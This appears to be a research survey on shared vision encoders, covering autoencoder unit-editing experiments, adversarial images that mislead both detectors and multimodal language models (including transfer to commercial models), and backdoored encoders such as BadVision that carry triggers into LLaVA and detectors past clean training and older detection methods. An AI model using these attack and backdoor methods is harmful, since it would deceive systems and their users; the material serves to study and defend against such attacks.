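Developers often adapt an encoder to a new task, which could make an existing autoencoder less useful. Lim and colleagues tested this with MaPLe, a method that adds trained tokens to CLIP's inputs and early layers but leaves its weights unchanged. They applied the same autoencoder to the original and adapted models and compared the units most active for each class.

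Adaptation raised accuracy on a flower dataset from 56.3% to 88.1% for the classes used in training. An average of 10.8 units per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and almost none became highly active only afterwards. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly changed how CLIP connected existing concepts to classes. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where 6.9 units per class were highly active both before and after adaptation and 4.1 became highly active only afterwards.

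This suggests that researchers could keep using an autoencoder after a similar adaptation. But an autoencoder trained only on the original CLIP may have no units for concepts that adaptation creates, so researchers could miss those concepts because they would be part of the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which could make the old units less reliable.

### Measuring both outputs after one edit

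With a shared encoder, researchers could edit one unit and measure the effect on both the object detector and the multimodal language model. No published study appears to have done this. Stevens and colleagues tested a segmentation head on DINOv2, and Pach and colleagues tested a language model on CLIP. Because the encoders differ, combining their results would not show how two components respond to the same edit.

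A suitable system would have a frozen encoder, a detector with a fixed list of classes and a language model that sends the detector no signal. If the detector and language model take features from different layers, researchers would have to edit the features at or before the earlier layer. They would choose a bicycle unit using one set of photographs and test it on other photographs that each contain a bicycle and a van. For each test photograph, they would set the unit to zero in every patch, add the reconstruction error back and pass the same edited tokens to both components.

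For the detector, they would record the confidence score for "bicycle" on the box that best matches the annotated bicycle, before removing low-scoring boxes. For the language model, they would ask whether there is a bicycle and record

s = log p(yes) − log p(no).

These scores can reveal small effects that don't change the final list of boxes or the written answer. They are on different scales, so the researchers should compare each change in score with the changes that control edits cause in the same component.

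One control is an edit of equal size in a random direction. This control is easy to pass because a random direction in a 1,024-dimensional space typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so the edit may barely affect the information that either component uses. A stricter control is to suppress another unit that is active in the same patches, with the edit scaled to the same length. In a similar comparison on CLIP, Lim and colleagues found that removing a class's most active units sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random units had little effect until the number was large.

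A second control passes the autoencoder's reconstruction to both components without changing any unit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes this control and random units in its tests of an aircraft classifier. If the detector stops detecting the bicycle when it receives the unedited reconstruction, the autoencoder has missed information that the detector needs. Adding the reconstruction error back during the main edit prevents this failure, but the units still don't represent the missing information.

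The third control is the van. After the bicycle edit, the researchers would measure the detector's score for the van and ask the language model about it. They could also suppress a van unit and check that both components still report the bicycle.

| Detector's bicycle score | Language model's bicycle score | Control results | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Little change | Both components use the information in this unit |
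| Falls | Little change | Little change | The detector depends on the unit; the language model uses other units or guesses from the scene |
| Little change | Falls | Little change | The language model depends on the unit; the detector uses other information, such as outlines |
| Little change | Little change | Little change | Neither depends on the unit alone, or the edit was too small |
| Falls | Falls | Similar falls for the van or after control edits | The edit damaged the features in general |

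The cases in the second and third rows may be common, because Fel and colleagues found little overlap between the units important to different heads. As in the earlier three-feature example, a change along one direction can affect one component and not the other.

Researchers should also repeat the edit on the bicycle's patches alone. If the language model's answer changes when every patch is edited but not when only the bicycle's patches are, the model may be using information about the bicycle that the encoder has spread to other patches. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar comparison, suppressing a unit either at its most active position or at all 49 positions in the feature map.

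The experiment could also help explain why the detector and the language model disagree. If the detector finds a bicycle that the language model doesn't report, researchers could gradually raise the bicycle unit in the patches inside the detector's box. If a small increase changes the answer, the language model can use this information, but the original signal may have been too weak. If no reasonable increase changes it, the projector may be losing the information or the language model may not be using it. Researchers could apply the same increase to photographs without bicycles to check whether the edit just makes the language model answer yes more often.

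### When a unit does not match a concept

These interpretations assume that the unit represents bicycles and little else. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The best original unit in each CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder units scored between 0.57 and 1.00. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. But the scores above are only for the best units, and a smaller fraction of units scored well in very wide autoencoders like the one used for the pencil edit.

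When the number of active units is limited, the autoencoder that reconstructs tokens best can be one whose units each combine several concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this mixing as well as reconstruction error and the number of active units. If a bicycle unit also represents cycle lanes, suppressing it might change the language model's answer by removing the lane, even if the model never used the bicycle.

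Conversely, several units may share one concept. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that a unit's activation map often has holes inside the object it should cover, because other units represent those patches. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which treats every patch separately and would stay the same if the patches were shuffled. Suppressing one unit could then remove only parts of the bicycle and leave enough for the detector to find it.

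Mencattini and colleagues propose an autoencoder that encourages neighbouring patches to share units. It recovered known concepts better than standard versions in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less well. A detector may need that detail to place the edges of a box. Researchers could also suppress a group of related units together and compare the effect with that of suppressing a control group of the same size.

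### Features outside their normal range

An edit can also produce features that no real photograph would produce. Guo and colleagues found that almost all of a typical edit lay outside the variation in their observed examples. This is partly because they compared at most 11 examples at a time, so it does not prove that no real photograph could produce the edited features. But it does mean that the observed examples gave little information about how the model would respond to the edited features.

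Some edits are more clearly unnatural. Pach and colleagues suppressed objects by using negative values, although active units normally have positive ones. They also gave the pencil unit the same value in every patch of a blank image. Removing an object can also lead the language model to describe something else in its place. When Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a photograph of a couch, the model described a person sitting there. Given equally strange features, a detector might miss the van or draw boxes around nothing.

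Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may represent some concepts as regions between typical examples, rather than as single directions. If so, moving a token further in the bicycle direction could take it out of the bicycle region. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping each unit within the range of values it takes on real photographs and by increasing the edit in small steps. If the smallest edits have the effect the gradient predicts but larger ones suddenly affect everything, the larger edits are probably unreliable.

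### Dependence on the autoencoder's training data

An autoencoder can only learn units for patterns in its training data. Pach, Lim, Stevens, Fel and their colleagues all trained theirs on ImageNet, whose photographs differ from busy street scenes. Lim and colleagues found that units kept their meaning on other datasets that contained the same concepts. When a concept was absent, its unit was only weakly active or responded to images with no clear theme.

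The evidence from unusual images is mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on autoencoder units derived from DINOv2's summary of each image. These classifiers were more accurate than ones trained directly on DINOv2's features for sketches (63.4% versus 62.2%) and unusually difficult photographs (61.8% versus 58.2%), but less accurate for artistic images (66.3% versus 75.2%). The researchers also found signs, which they call preliminary, that images and text about the same concept activate some of the same units inside LLaVA.

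NeuronEye had a similar problem with medical images. Its autoencoder, which Yan and colleagues trained on a general set of photographs and questions, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on a medical test from 65.3% to 63.1%. In a shared driving system, an autoencoder trained only on ordinary photographs might have no separate unit for a bicycle at night. Suppressing its daytime bicycle unit would then show little about the detector or the language model.

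Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different units. Fel and colleagues reduced this variation by requiring each unit's direction to be a weighted average of real tokens. For the two-output experiment, researchers could train several autoencoders on images like those the system will process, choose a bicycle unit in each and check whether both components respond in the same way every time.

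## Can one altered image mislead both components?

A small alteration to an image can reduce performance on several tasks that use the same encoder, even if the attacker knows nothing about those tasks. Researchers have shown this for classification, segmentation, captioning and question answering. Apparently nobody has tested it on an object detector and a multimodal language model that share an encoder, so the evidence for that pair is indirect. Making both components give the same false result, chosen by the attacker, is harder than making both fail. The best evidence that it can work comes from models that output bounding boxes as text.

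### Attacking one task or attacking the features

An attacker who wants to mislead the detector looks for a perturbation δ that makes its output as wrong as possible:

maximise L_det(g(f(x + δ)), d) subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

Here L_det measures how far the new detections are from d, the detections for the unaltered photograph, and ε limits the size of the change. The attacker needs the detection head g to compute L_det. The same kind of attack on the language model would require the projector, the language model and a likely prompt, and it would produce a different δ.

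A task-agnostic attack needs only the encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, use the objective

minimise cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε,

where μ is the average of the features over a set of ordinary images. The cosine is 1 when the altered features point in the same direction as the originals and −1 when they point in the opposite direction. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders' features all lie far from zero, which makes any two images look similar.

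The earlier three-feature example shows how this can harm components that the attacker never saw. Suppose the features, measured from their average, are (2, 1, 0), so the detector's score for "bicycle" is 3 and the language side's is 1. If the attack reverses the features to (−2, −1, 0), the scores become −3 and −1, and the score of any other linear head changes sign too. A weaker attack might only reach (1, −2, 3), which is at right angles to the original. The detector's score falls to −1, but the language side's stays at 1. Real components aren't linear and real attacks rarely achieve a full reversal, so researchers have to measure the damage to each component.

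Anyone who can download the encoder's weights can mount a task-agnostic attack. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare images against a known open model and use them on any system with the same encoder. The idea dates back at least to *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), which describes a single perturbation or patch that works on many images and fools models built on a public encoder. Most of the attacks below compute a new perturbation for each image. Planting a trigger, unlike these attacks, would require access to the weights that the victim installs.

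### One perturbation and several tasks

Pulfer and colleagues trained a classification head and a segmentation head on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, using photographs from PASCAL VOC. They compared attacks of equal strength, with a typical pixel change of about 1% of the range from black to white. Some attacks targeted a head, and others targeted the patch tokens or the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. The table gives the results for the smallest DINOv2.

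| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 |

The attack on the patch tokens lowered the score on each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task. On the next larger DINOv2, it lowered the segmentation score slightly more than the segmentation attack did, to 7.5 instead of 8.9. Ordinary distortions had much less effect. A strong blur, for example, left the smallest model with scores of 94.5 for classification and 80.3 for segmentation.

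Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one task carry over poorly to others. This is true of their segmentation attack, but their classification attack reduced the segmentation score to 19.8, about as much as the attack on the class token did. In their example images, the classification attack mostly left the outlines of objects in place and changed their labels. A detector might similarly draw a good box around the van but give it the wrong label.

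The attack was most effective when it targeted the patch tokens of DINOv2's last layer, which both heads used. Targeting the patch tokens of the fifth of the 12 layers left classification at 72.6 and segmentation at 50.1. If a detection head and a projector use different layers, as they might with Perception Encoder, an attack on one component's layer could therefore affect the other component less.

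Pulfer and colleagues tested language tasks by attacking PaliGemma, which connects a SigLIP encoder to the Gemma language model. They computed the perturbations using only SigLIP. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

| PaliGemma task | No attack | Encoder attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Counting questions (%) | 72.5 | 38.7 |
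| Yes-or-no questions (%) | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| Other questions (%) | 76.9 | 41.6 |

A perturbation about half as strong still reduced the captioning score to 33.0. Performance fell least on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because a model can often guess the answer. For example, a language model could correctly answer "Is there a bicycle?" even when the attack has destroyed most of the useful information in the features.

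Pulfer and colleagues found that their attack can change which parts of an image an encoder attends to. They suspect that this would harm detectors, but they did not run a detection benchmark. They used DINOv2 for the classification and segmentation heads and SigLIP for the language model, so even if segmentation is a fair substitute for detection, the experiments don't show one altered image misleading both a vision head and a language model.

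In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attack both the encoder's features and its attention, which controls how patches exchange information. They tested the attack on a similar range of tasks (classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation), using the same perturbation for every task that shared an encoder. With one vision transformer, the attack changed the classification in 98.4% of cases, compared with 99.9% for a standard attack that also used the correct labels.

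Silva and colleagues found that attacking attention worked better against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, while attacking the final features worked better against classification and retrieval. They did not test detection, which also depends on fine spatial detail and so may behave like the first three tasks.

### From the encoder to the language model's answer

A change in the features could still disappear in the projector or have little effect on the answer. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two multimodal language models with CLIP encoders. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered patch tokens. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA when each pixel value could change by at most 4 levels out of 255.

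| Test | No attack | Class token attacked | Patch tokens attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 25.5 | 7.1 |
| VQAv2, general questions (%) | 74.5 | 50.0 | 38.4 |
| POPE, whether an object is present (F1) | 84.5 | 59.1 | 42.8 |

LLaVA, like most detection heads, uses the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token affects it only indirectly. The perturbation that works best against the language model therefore also disturbs the features a detector would use.

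Mei and colleagues also compared their method, which uses only the encoder, with attacks that use the entire model. The strongest of these reduced the captioning score to 3.1 and accuracy on questions about text in images from 37.1% to zero. The encoder attack was weaker, reducing the captioning score to 7.1 and accuracy to 10.1%, but it took about a fifth as long.

They also prove that a linear projector can't completely remove the change if its matrix W satisfies a certain condition. If σ is the smallest factor by which W can stretch or shrink a change in the features, then

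‖W·Δz‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖.

For example, if σ is 0.1 and the features move a distance of 50, the projected tokens must move at least 5. The result requires σ to be greater than zero. It applies to the original LLaVA, which projects features with a single matrix, but not directly to LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer projector. The experiments are therefore better evidence for LLaVA-1.5 than the proof is. Averaging tokens before the language model, as ContextDET does, can also cancel some changes. The proof doesn't guarantee that the language model will give a wrong answer, and it has no equivalent for a detector, which typically has far fewer outputs than input features.

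Captioning suffered more than question answering in these tests. Mei and colleagues suggest that the language model relies more on the prompt when it answers a question. In their example, average attention to the prompt was 0.47 for a question and 0.35 for a caption. An ordinary detector has no prompt, so it could be more vulnerable than a language model answering questions, but this needs a direct test.

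### A test that includes an object detector

In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked the original CLIP, the object detector DenseCLIP, or both, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. DenseCLIP is a Mask R-CNN detector whose developers started with CLIP's encoder and fine-tuned it for detection. Liu and colleagues measured the detector's average precision on COCO and how often CLIP ranked the correct caption first for an image.

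| Target of the attack | Detection (average precision) | Correct caption ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.24 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| Detector | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| Both at once | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Detector first, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.24 |

An attack on either model nearly destroyed that model's performance but had only a modest effect on the other's. A common origin therefore isn't always enough for an attack to carry over. The two encoders' weights were related but not identical, so these results don't show what would happen if the detector and CLIP used the same features.

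Liu and colleagues found that attacking both models at once mostly affected the detector. The two attack gradients often conflicted, and the detector's tended to dominate, much as one loss can dominate in joint training. Computing the perturbation in two stages avoided most of this problem and produced single altered images that could mislead both models. This attack requires the weights of both models, whereas a task-agnostic attack needs only the public encoder.

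Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on detection and segmentation often transfer better than attacks on broader tasks such as retrieval. Their single-target results don't support this for detection. The attack on the detector reduced CLIP's score by 9%, while the attack on CLIP reduced the detector's by about 15%. The paper gives two figures for how much the two-stage attack reduced detection performance, 78.8% and 89.8%, but either would be a large effect.

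This is only partial evidence about a multimodal language model. Retrieving a caption is different from writing an answer, and the attack on CLIP targeted its matching of images to text, not its patch-level features. The CLIP and DenseCLIP encoders were also ResNets, while most of the encoders in the previous experiments were vision transformers. A patch-token attack on a transformer might be easier or harder to transfer to a fine-tuned detector.

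### When attacks fail to carry over

Pulfer and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning more directly. They computed perturbations on three public encoders, then applied these perturbations to versions they had fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. Like DINOv2, MAE and MSN are encoders trained on unlabeled images. The table gives classification accuracy under the feature attack.

| Original encoder | No fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
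|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gave little protection, but full fine-tuning prevented most of the damage. The fully fine-tuned DINOv2 was more accurate under attack than the original was without one (90.5%). These results suggest that the same image could still mislead both a detector and a language model if they use LoRA versions of the same encoder. An attack computed on the public weights would probably affect a component much less if its developers had fully fine-tuned the encoder.

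The DenseCLIP results fit this pattern, but fine-tuning is not a reliable defence. Training briefly or with a low learning rate could leave an encoder close to the original, even if every weight was trainable. An attacker might also obtain the fine-tuned weights, and then their distance from the public version would not matter.

Attacks usually transferred poorly between different families of encoders. In one test, Pulfer and colleagues computed a perturbation on iBOT, a relative of DINOv2, and made it about 2.5 times as strong as in the main experiments. The basic feature attack reduced the original DINOv2's accuracy only from 90.5% to 85.5%. A more advanced optimisation method reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 39.2% and MAE's from 71.5% to 13.5%. Using different encoders therefore made the attack harder but did not reliably stop it.

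Pulfer and colleagues also report that their attack fails after changes such as resizing or flipping the image. If a detector and a language model run separate copies of the same encoder on differently prepared images, a perturbation that works in one copy could therefore fail in the other. If both components use one forward pass, the image preparation is the same for both.

Attackers can choose encoders that produce more transferable perturbations. Mei and colleagues tested versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images, including one called FARE. They computed attacks on ordinary CLIP and on FARE, allowing pixel changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, then applied them to language models with other encoders.

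| Captioning model (CIDEr) | No attack | Attack from ordinary CLIP | Attack from FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

Attacks built on the hardened encoder worked better against all three models. Mei and colleagues explain that an attack on ordinary CLIP can exploit fragile features that other encoders don't share. FARE is less sensitive to such features, so an attack on it has to change the image's meaning more, and such changes are more likely to affect other encoders. Hardening an encoder can therefore help its own users while also making it more useful for attacking other systems.

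### Attacking the regions that the language model uses

An encoder and the language model connected to it can also attend most to different parts of an image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the most important fifth of patches in CLIP's attention maps with the most important fifth in LLaVA's. The number of patches in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.112. Two random selections would score about 0.111, since they would share 4% of the image's patches and together cover 36%. CLIP's attention was therefore no better than chance at indicating what LLaVA attended to.

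A different map, which used CLIP to find the patches most relevant to a written caption, scored 0.223. Attention alone doesn't prove that a model relies on a region, but Zhang and colleagues also tested hiding patches. Hiding the patches this map selected removed more of the important words from the model's captions than hiding random patches did.

They then designed an attack that concentrates on these regions. With CLIP as the source, it succeeded on 55.4% of images for LLaVA, 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% for InternVL3. The best earlier method in the comparison achieved 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded, so these percentages depend partly on its judgement.

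Zhang and colleagues also attacked commercial models without access to their weights. They combined three CLIP encoders and varied the images during optimisation, and the attacks succeeded 81.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attacker therefore doesn't always need the victim's exact encoder, and such attacks needn't be sensitive to resizing.

It's less clear what this attack would do to a detector. If the caption says "a cyclist next to a van", the attack will concentrate on those two objects and may leave a pedestrian in the background almost unchanged, so the detector could still find the pedestrian. The detector might also use the edges of the van while the language model uses some other part, so even an attack on the van could affect one component more than the other.

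### Making both components report the same false object

Most of the attacks above succeed if they make an output wrong in any way. The detector might miss the bicycle while the language model describes a dog, and the disagreement could reveal the error. A targeted attack is designed to make both components report the same false object, such as a motorcycle in place of the bicycle.

One approach is to make the features of the altered photograph match those of another image, x_t, which the attacker has chosen:

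minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖ subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

If the match were exact, both components would respond as they do to x_t. An approximate match does not guarantee this, because the two components may be sensitive to different parts of the remaining error.

In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on ten small image encoders, with classification heads that the attacker had not seen. When both the attacker and the classifier used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, almost every altered image received the target's label. When the classifier instead used a set of animal photographs, the success rate fell to 60.8% on average, with individual encoders ranging from 21.2% to 98.3%. They did not test detectors or language models, where an attack would have to make many patch tokens match the target's instead of a single classification.

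An attacker can also use text as the target. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes images that look normal to people but whose features match those of a chosen text or sound. These images caused errors in several tasks that used the same features, including classification and text generation. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), however, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues reduced the attack's success to nearly zero on the ImageBind encoder by cleaning the altered inputs with generative models and combining the results from several cleaned versions.

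*One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a consistent falsehood. It attacks Florence-2, a model that performs different visual tasks in response to different instructions. For each of 3,000 COCO photographs, the dataset specifies a real object and a false one to replace it, such as a bicycle and a motorcycle. The attack moves the features of the real object's patches towards the name of the false object and away from other names.

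For captioning, the attack succeeded if the text named the false object and not the real one. For detection, it succeeded if the model gave the false label to a box that closely matched the real object's. The other two tasks were to name the object in a given box and to find the false object by name. The table compares this attack with ones that targeted only captioning or only detection.

| Target of the attack | Captioning success (%) | Detection success (%) | All four tasks (%) |
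|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Detection | 45.1 | 82.7 | 31.6 |
| Features of the object | 76.5 | 56.5 | 47.1 |

The feature attack was weaker than the specialised attacks on their own tasks, but it was the most likely to produce the same false object in all four tasks. It did so 47.1% of the time, about twice the 24% expected if its successes on each task had been independent. When it succeeded on detection, it also succeeded on all three other tasks about 83% of the time. The failures were strongly linked, as one would expect if they came from the same changed features.

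Concentrating on the object made the attack more effective. When Zhao and colleagues instead used features from the whole image, with the same competing names, only 15% of the images misled all four tasks. The attack also generally succeeded more often when the real and false objects were similar, such as two animals or two vehicles. Each real object filled between 10% and 50% of the photograph, so the results may not apply to smaller objects, such as a distant cyclist in a busy street.

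Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, later used the same dataset to test an attack that searches through many candidate perturbations. It misled Florence-2 on all four tasks for 44.3% of images, compared with 35.5% for the earlier method when they tested it. Both rates were below the 47.1% that Zhao and colleagues had reported, even though Lin and colleagues allowed pixel changes twice as large. The exact success rate is therefore uncertain, but both teams found that one image can often produce the same falsehood in several tasks.

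Florence-2 is a less demanding test than a detector paired with a separate language model. It has no detection head and writes its boxes as text, so its captions and boxes share more than the encoder. The attack also relies on image features that the model can compare with words. With an encoder trained only on images, such as DINOv3, an attacker would probably need a target image or another source of features for the false object.

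An attack on separate models was much less successful. *XSPA* (2026) describes a perturbation that changes only a sparse, X-shaped set of pixels. It made CLIP assign the chosen false label to 177 of 214 suitable images. LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one chosen false answer for nine of the images. BLIP-2 never included the chosen object in its captions, so no image misled all three models as intended. The sparse perturbation and the differences between the models could both have contributed to this failure, and the result doesn't show whether a stronger attack on a shared encoder would also fail.

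## Can a tampered encoder carry a backdoor into both components?

A backdoored encoder can pass its hidden behaviour to an object detector or to a multimodal language model, even if developers train everything after the encoder on clean data. Researchers have shown this for each component separately, using different encoders and triggers. Apparently nobody has connected both components to one backdoored encoder, so the evidence that a single trigger could mislead both is indirect.

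### Why clean training does not remove the trigger

Suppose a team downloads an encoder, freezes it, and trains a detection head and a projector on its own correctly labelled photographs. Unknown to the team, someone altered the encoder before publishing it. If f is the original encoder, f′ the altered one, e the trigger and x_t a target image that the attacker chose, the attacker wants

f′(x) ≈ f(x) and f′(x ⊕ e) ≈ f(x_t),

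where x ⊕ e is the photograph x with the trigger added. The team's photographs don't contain the trigger, so training never penalises the encoder's response to it. Training couldn't correct the response anyway, because the encoder's weights are frozen.

In the three-feature example, the detector's weights for "bicycle" were (1, 1, 0) and the language side's were (0, 1, 1). Suppose a bicycle produces the features (1, 1, 1) and an empty road produces (0, 0, 0). Both components give the bicycle a score of 2 and the road a score of 0. The altered encoder produces the same features for these photographs, so training on clean data leads to the same weights. But if it also produces (1, 1, 1) for an empty road with a certain sticker on it, both components will report a bicycle. Retraining them from scratch wouldn't help, because any component that recognises bicycles from these features will also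 respond to the sticker.

An attacker who plants a backdoor, unlike one who alters images to fool an untampered encoder, adapts the encoder's weights to the trigger in advance. The same trigger then works on almost any image.

### From classifiers to language models

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced this kind of attack on self-supervised encoders. The attacker could be the provider that trains the encoder or a third party that alters a public encoder and republishes it. Neither needs access to the victim's training data. In one test, the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. A classifier trained on clean data using the tampered encoder labelled 99.7% of the images with the square as trucks, compared with 10.4% using the original encoder. Accuracy on ordinary images did not change.

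Jia and colleagues also attacked three classifiers through one encoder, with success rates between 93% and 100%. Each classifier had its own trigger, so this did not show that one trigger can mislead several components. The attack also depended on the classifier correctly classifying the attacker's target image. When the target was either of two other truck photographs, both of which the classifier misclassified, success fell to 11.6% and 0.2%. If the same is true in a shared system, the attack could make both components report the same false object only if both recognised the target.

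In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) extended the idea to multimodal language models with an attack called BadVision. The attacker has the original encoder and a set of ordinary images, but knows nothing about the language model or its tasks. The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every image, that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Liu and Zhang first optimised the pattern on the original encoder so that it moved the features towards the target, then altered the encoder's weights so that the pattern moved them the rest of the way.

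BadVision was tested on the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and the EVA encoder in MiniGPT-4. An attack succeeded if the caption named the main subject of the target image, such as a cat lying on a rug. Across five datasets, BadVision succeeded on 100% of images with LLaVA and 98–99% with MiniGPT-4. A universal perturbation of the same strength, applied to the untampered encoders, succeeded on 10–53% of images with LLaVA and 0–3% with MiniGPT-4. Most of the backdoor's effect therefore came from the altered weights.

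The table shows how LLaVA-1.5 performed with the original and altered encoders.

| Test | Original encoder | Altered encoder, no trigger | Altered encoder, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions (%) | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| GQA, everyday scenes (%) | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| POPE, random split (F1) | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 |

Liu and Zhang report an average loss of 1.4 points on ordinary images across eight benchmarks, although the loss calculated from the scores in their table is 1.8 points. Nearly all the loss was in captioning, so a team that tested only question answering would probably miss it. With the trigger, LLaVA's accuracy was about 35%, but that figure is inflated by yes-or-no questions, which made up more than a third of the total. LLaVA got 54% of those right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and only about 15% of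 the open-ended questions.

The backdoor in the altered encoder also worked in the larger LLaVA-13B, with 100% success and no further backdoor training. This is direct evidence that one altered file can affect several systems, but both systems tested were language models of the same family.

### Does the backdoor reach a detector?

An encoder backdoor that works on a classifier can fail almost completely on a detector. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* by backdooring encoders, freezing them and training standard detectors on top. For detection, an attack succeeded if the detector drew a box around the trigger and gave it the attacker's label, here "banana". The first three rows of the table use ImageNet for detection, and the others use COCO.

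| Backdoor | Encoder | Classification success (%) | Detection success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet-50, trained with labels | 99.99 | 0.03 |
| Blended | ResNet-50, trained with labels | 99.99 | 9.37 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | ResNet-50, trained with labels | 100.00 | 88.20 |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-50, self-supervised | 73.71 | 0.40 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | ResNet-50, self-supervised | 98.38 | 37.60 |
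| Pre-trained Trojan | ViTAEv2-H, a vision transformer | 100.00 | 55.60 |

Liu and colleagues explain that older backdoors associate the target label with the combination of a trigger and its background. This is enough for a classifier, which labels the whole image, but a detector labels individual regions. Their attack, Pre-trained Trojan, gives the trigger textures from the target class and trains the encoder on the trigger alone against a plain background. When they placed the same trigger on ordinary photographs during training, the attack's success rate on object detection fell from 88.2% to 20.4%.

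With the ResNet-50 trained on labels, Pre-trained Trojan succeeded on 87–99% of COCO images, depending on the target class. For the banana target, the detector's average precision on clean images was 49.8, compared with 49.4 with an untampered encoder, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The self-supervised result, which is more relevant to encoders such as DINOv3, was much lower at 37.6%. The attack succeeded only 10–12% of the time on two detectors that locate cars in three dimensions, and their accuracy on clean images also fell noticeably.

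### What would happen with both components attached?

The two main experiments differ too much for their results to be combined. BadVision makes the features of the whole image resemble those of another image, while Pre-trained Trojan adds one false object to the scene. They also used different encoders and triggers. Liu and Zhang did not test BadVision on a detector, and Liu and colleagues did not test Pre-trained Trojan on a language model; they list multimodal models as future work.

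One trigger could still plausibly mislead both components. BadVision changes the detailed features that LLaVA receives, and a detection head would use the same kind of features. If they resembled those of a photograph of a cat closely enough, the detector might draw a box where the cat was in that photograph, while the language model described the cat and neither reported the van or the cyclist. But the match was only partial, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 for CLIP and 0.76 for EVA. That was enough for a caption, but a detector might need a closer match to place a box.

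The effect of Pre-trained Trojan on a language model is harder to predict. The model might mention a banana on the side of the van, or describe the rest of the street and leave out the banana. An attack that works on one encoder can also fail on another. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to their task, it succeeded on 99–100% of images with EVA but about 2% with CLIP, where it also ruined LLaVA's captions for ordinary images.

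Liu and Zhang also acknowledge that image transformations can destroy their trigger. If the two components run separate copies of the encoder on differently prepared images, the trigger might therefore mislead only one of them, as with adversarial perturbations.

Fine-tuning the encoder on clean data gives uncertain protection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of a backdoored ResNet-50 for six epochs, and detection success fell from 88% to below 20%. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their altered CLIP on 30,000 clean images for three epochs, and the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. The experiments used different encoders, triggers and amounts of training, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would be enough.

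### Why older detection methods fail

Many methods for finding backdoors were designed for classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the model assign images to that class, then checks whether one class is unusually easy to reach. Jia and colleagues found that it missed all three backdoored classifiers they tested. MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks, was 50% accurate on their classifiers and 52% accurate on their encoders, about the same as guessing.

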